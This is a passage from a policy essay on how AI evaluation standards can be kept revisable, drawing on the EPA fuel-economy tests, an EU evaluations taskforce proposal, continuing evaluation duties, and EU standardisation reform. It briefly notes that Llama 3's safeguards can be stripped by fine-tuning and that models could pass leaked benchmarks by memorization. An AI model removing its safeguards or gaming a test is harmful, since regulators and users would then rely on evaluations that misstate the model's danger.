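The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know enough, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A test is easiest to change before its weaknesses are known. In 1975 Congress could easily have chosen any procedure, but it could not have known that hybrids would expose the weakness of a test run without the heater. By 2006 EPA understood the weakness well, but 30 years of fleet standards depended on the test.

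Collingridge advised people who must decide early to prefer choices they can easily correct, and to look actively for signs that they were wrong. The car example suggests that where lawmakers write the test down matters a great deal. EPA set the method for the labels by regulation and could revise it the same way, although it did so only after Congress ordered it to. The fleet procedures are in the statute itself.

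Waiting for better knowledge is also possible, but it has drawbacks if the technology is dangerous or if an unsuitable older test is used in the meantime. Most proposals for AI instead try to make tests easier to correct.

### Dates for review and expiry

The simplest proposal is to put a date in the rule. This can be a review date, when officials must look at the test again but it stays in force if they do nothing, or an expiry date, when it lapses and leaves no test in force unless they renew it. Doing nothing is usually easier than acting, so the old test is more likely to survive a review date than an expiry date.

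EPA committed to evaluating the method behind its labels every several years, and it said it would refit the curves periodically as technology changed. Manufacturers complained that they might get only days of warning before new curves applied, because a model year can begin almost a year before the calendar year it is named for. EPA agreed to publish each new set of curves about six months before the earliest date manufacturers could start selling the cars it applied to.

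Frequent changes cost manufacturers money and make results harder to compare. They also give companies more chances to lobby. A large firm can send lawyers to every review, while a small firm or a charity may be able to send them to only one. The recent change to the American fleet standard shows that if officials can easily raise a number, they can also easily lower it. The next version of a test may suit whoever has the most influence that year, although people who worry about lock-in tend to assume it will be better.

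A compromise would be to let only the legal benefit of passing the old test expire. After five years, say, a company could still use the old test, but passing it would no longer be enough to show compliance. A product already on the market would not suddenly become illegal, and its maker would have a reason to switch to the new test. This differs from the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical AI, which let the product change while the criterion stays the same.

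### A standing taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent group of experts to keep the EU's tests of general-purpose models up to date. It would publish new standards about every twelve months, or sooner after a serious warning. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit the tests that companies, officials and those evaluators run.

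The taskforce would work towards four qualities in tests. Internal validity means a result is true of the test and does not come from a mistake in the method, such as too few questions. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means others can repeat the test with the same data and code and get consistent results. Portability means another organisation can easily run the test on its own equipment.

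Their example of poor external validity is Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so a refusal in Meta's test is weak evidence of what the model will do in other hands. A standard that required testers to try removing the safeguards would fix this. Like other rules about method, it could outlast the test itself, because it would still make sense after someone had replaced every question.

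Paskov and colleagues would put the taskforce inside one of two bodies that the AI Act already provides for. The Act's scientific panel excludes people who work for AI companies, while its advisory forum admits them. Choosing between the two is difficult because the companies know the most about the models but also have the most to gain from easy tests. Excluding their staff would not fully solve this problem, because the taskforce would still need the companies to supply documents, access to models without safeguards, and details of their own evaluations.

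They acknowledge several possible problems. The taskforce might be unable to match the salaries that AI companies pay, or its own procedures might make it too slow. Extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators at a time when there are too few. Companies could capture the taskforce. The mere existence of official standards could also make people think the risks are under control.

Annual updates would suit developers who release several models a year better than firms that build on those models. A firm that spends three years developing a CV-screening product would see three editions of the standard before it sold anything. The taskforce could reduce the burden by running each edition's tests alongside the previous edition's and publishing how the scores relate, as the car regulators did. This would add to its work, and the proposal does not include it.

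### Evaluation as a continuing duty

A different approach is to require people to keep evaluating their systems and let them choose the test. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that American law already provides much of the basis for this. Federal agencies have long had legal duties to measure how well their programmes work, gather evidence for policy and check the quality of what they buy. Ho and colleagues think agencies should apply these duties to AI, using pilots, randomised trials and monitoring after launch.

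A law school nearly bought a generative AI product under a contract that banned any "test or review" of it. Although the school had experts on AI governance and a committee on AI, it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency could not easily have accepted such a clause, because White House guidance tells agencies to keep measuring and evaluating the systems they use and to make sure their contracts allow it.

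The history of that guidance suggests that a duty to evaluate AI can outlast the categories of AI it first covered. The Biden administration's version applied to AI that affected people's safety or rights. The second Trump administration replaced those two categories with one, "high-impact AI", but kept the requirements to test a system in realistic conditions before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. A similar process may have survived the change of administration because neither version tied agencies to a particular test.

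A duty like this avoids locking anyone into a bad benchmark, and it tests the system as people use it, including the staff who work with it. But it is expensive, because a randomised trial in a benefits office takes months and needs enough cases to give a clear result. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the main difficulties, since an agency that has just bought a system is unlikely to want to find out that it does not work. Results from one office may also not apply to another, so buyers could not compare systems as easily as they can with a shared test.

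It also works best for harms that are limited and visible. An agency can watch for wrongful refusals of benefits and correct them, but nobody should use a live trial to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

NIST's 2026 guidance on benchmark tests of language models advises evaluators on how to choose tests, run them and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, so NIST can revise it easily, but companies that do poor tests can also ignore it. If buyers start to demand it in contracts, NIST would find it harder to change, and it would have some of the problems of a binding standard without the legal safeguards.

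### Faster European standards

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed to reform how Europe makes its standards, after delays had forced lawmakers to postpone parts of the AI Act. It wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the savings for businesses at €300 million a year.

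*Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026), by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, divides the six years into three stages. The Commission takes 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt its request. Drafting takes 3.1 years for a standard that begins in Europe and 4.4 years for one based on international work. Publishing the standard and citing it in the EU's Official Journal takes another 1.2 years.

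CEN and CENELEC attribute much of the drafting time to the extra checks a standard needs to have legal effect. European standards without legal effect take only 2.6 years to draft. The two bodies have an interest in this explanation, but even if it is right, drafting in 2.6 years would reduce the total time for a European standard only to 5.5 years. To reach four years, the Commission would also have to shorten its own stages or let some standards skip part of the process.

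Changing a test that laws depend on will be difficult, partly because officials have to check a test more carefully when it has more legal force. The European Parliament's research service reports that judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have raised the legal status of harmonised standards, which has made them slower to deliver (EPRS, 2026).

The proposal offers ways around the full process. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines, make more use of technical specifications from outside the official system, and let other organisations write standards when the need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission would also clarify when it can use "common specifications" because a standard is not ready. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology,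 and considers the present system poorly adapted to software.

For AI, using outside specifications could work like the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi proposed, with official bodies setting general duties and faster groups supplying the tests. A riskier part of the plan would let companies use interim results of standards work to help show that they comply with the law. They would get guidance sooner, but a test could gain legal weight before experts had finished debating it, and companies that had built products around the draft would then resist changes to the final version.

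Speed may also mean that fewer people take part. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three associations that represent small firms and builders support the plan's aims but want a stronger role for small businesses. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, recommends using the Commission's fallback only in exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for openness.

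The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the reform. Even if the reform works as planned, four years is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when the Commission published the proposal.

### The first compulsory tests of frontier models

Lawmakers may soon have to choose a first set of criteria, because proposals from late 2026 would require testing of the most capable models. The EU already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it leaves most of the choice of tests to a code of practice and the developers.

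Suppose a law banned the release of any model that solved more than 40% of a named set of hacking exercises. Everyone would know what the law required, and a court could easily check the result. But after two years the exercises might have leaked into training data, so a harmless model could exceed the limit by reproducing memorized answers. A dangerous model might also stay under the limit because the exercises did not cover a new kind of attack. Lawmakers would then have to amend the statute, as Congress would have to do to change the 1975 fuel tests.

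The law could instead state the danger, such as an AI system enabling an unskilled person to shut down a power station, and let a regulator name the tests in a document that it can revise. This makes the tests easier to correct, but it gives the regulator a lot of power and companies more reason to lobby. If lawmakers specify too little, companies may choose their own tests, as makers of high-risk systems can under the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

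Lawmakers could limit the regulator's discretion while still letting it change the test. They could require it to publish its reasons for each change, to run the old and new tests on the same models before switching, and to show whether the new pass mark is stricter. If the tests measure different things, the regulator would have to say so and justify the new pass mark on its own merits.

If a developer deletes a model, nobody can later run a better test on it and compare it with other models. A law could require developers to keep each tested model available to the regulator for several years after they withdraw it from sale. Storing a model costs very little compared with training it, although the developer would also have to keep it secure and maintain software that can run it.
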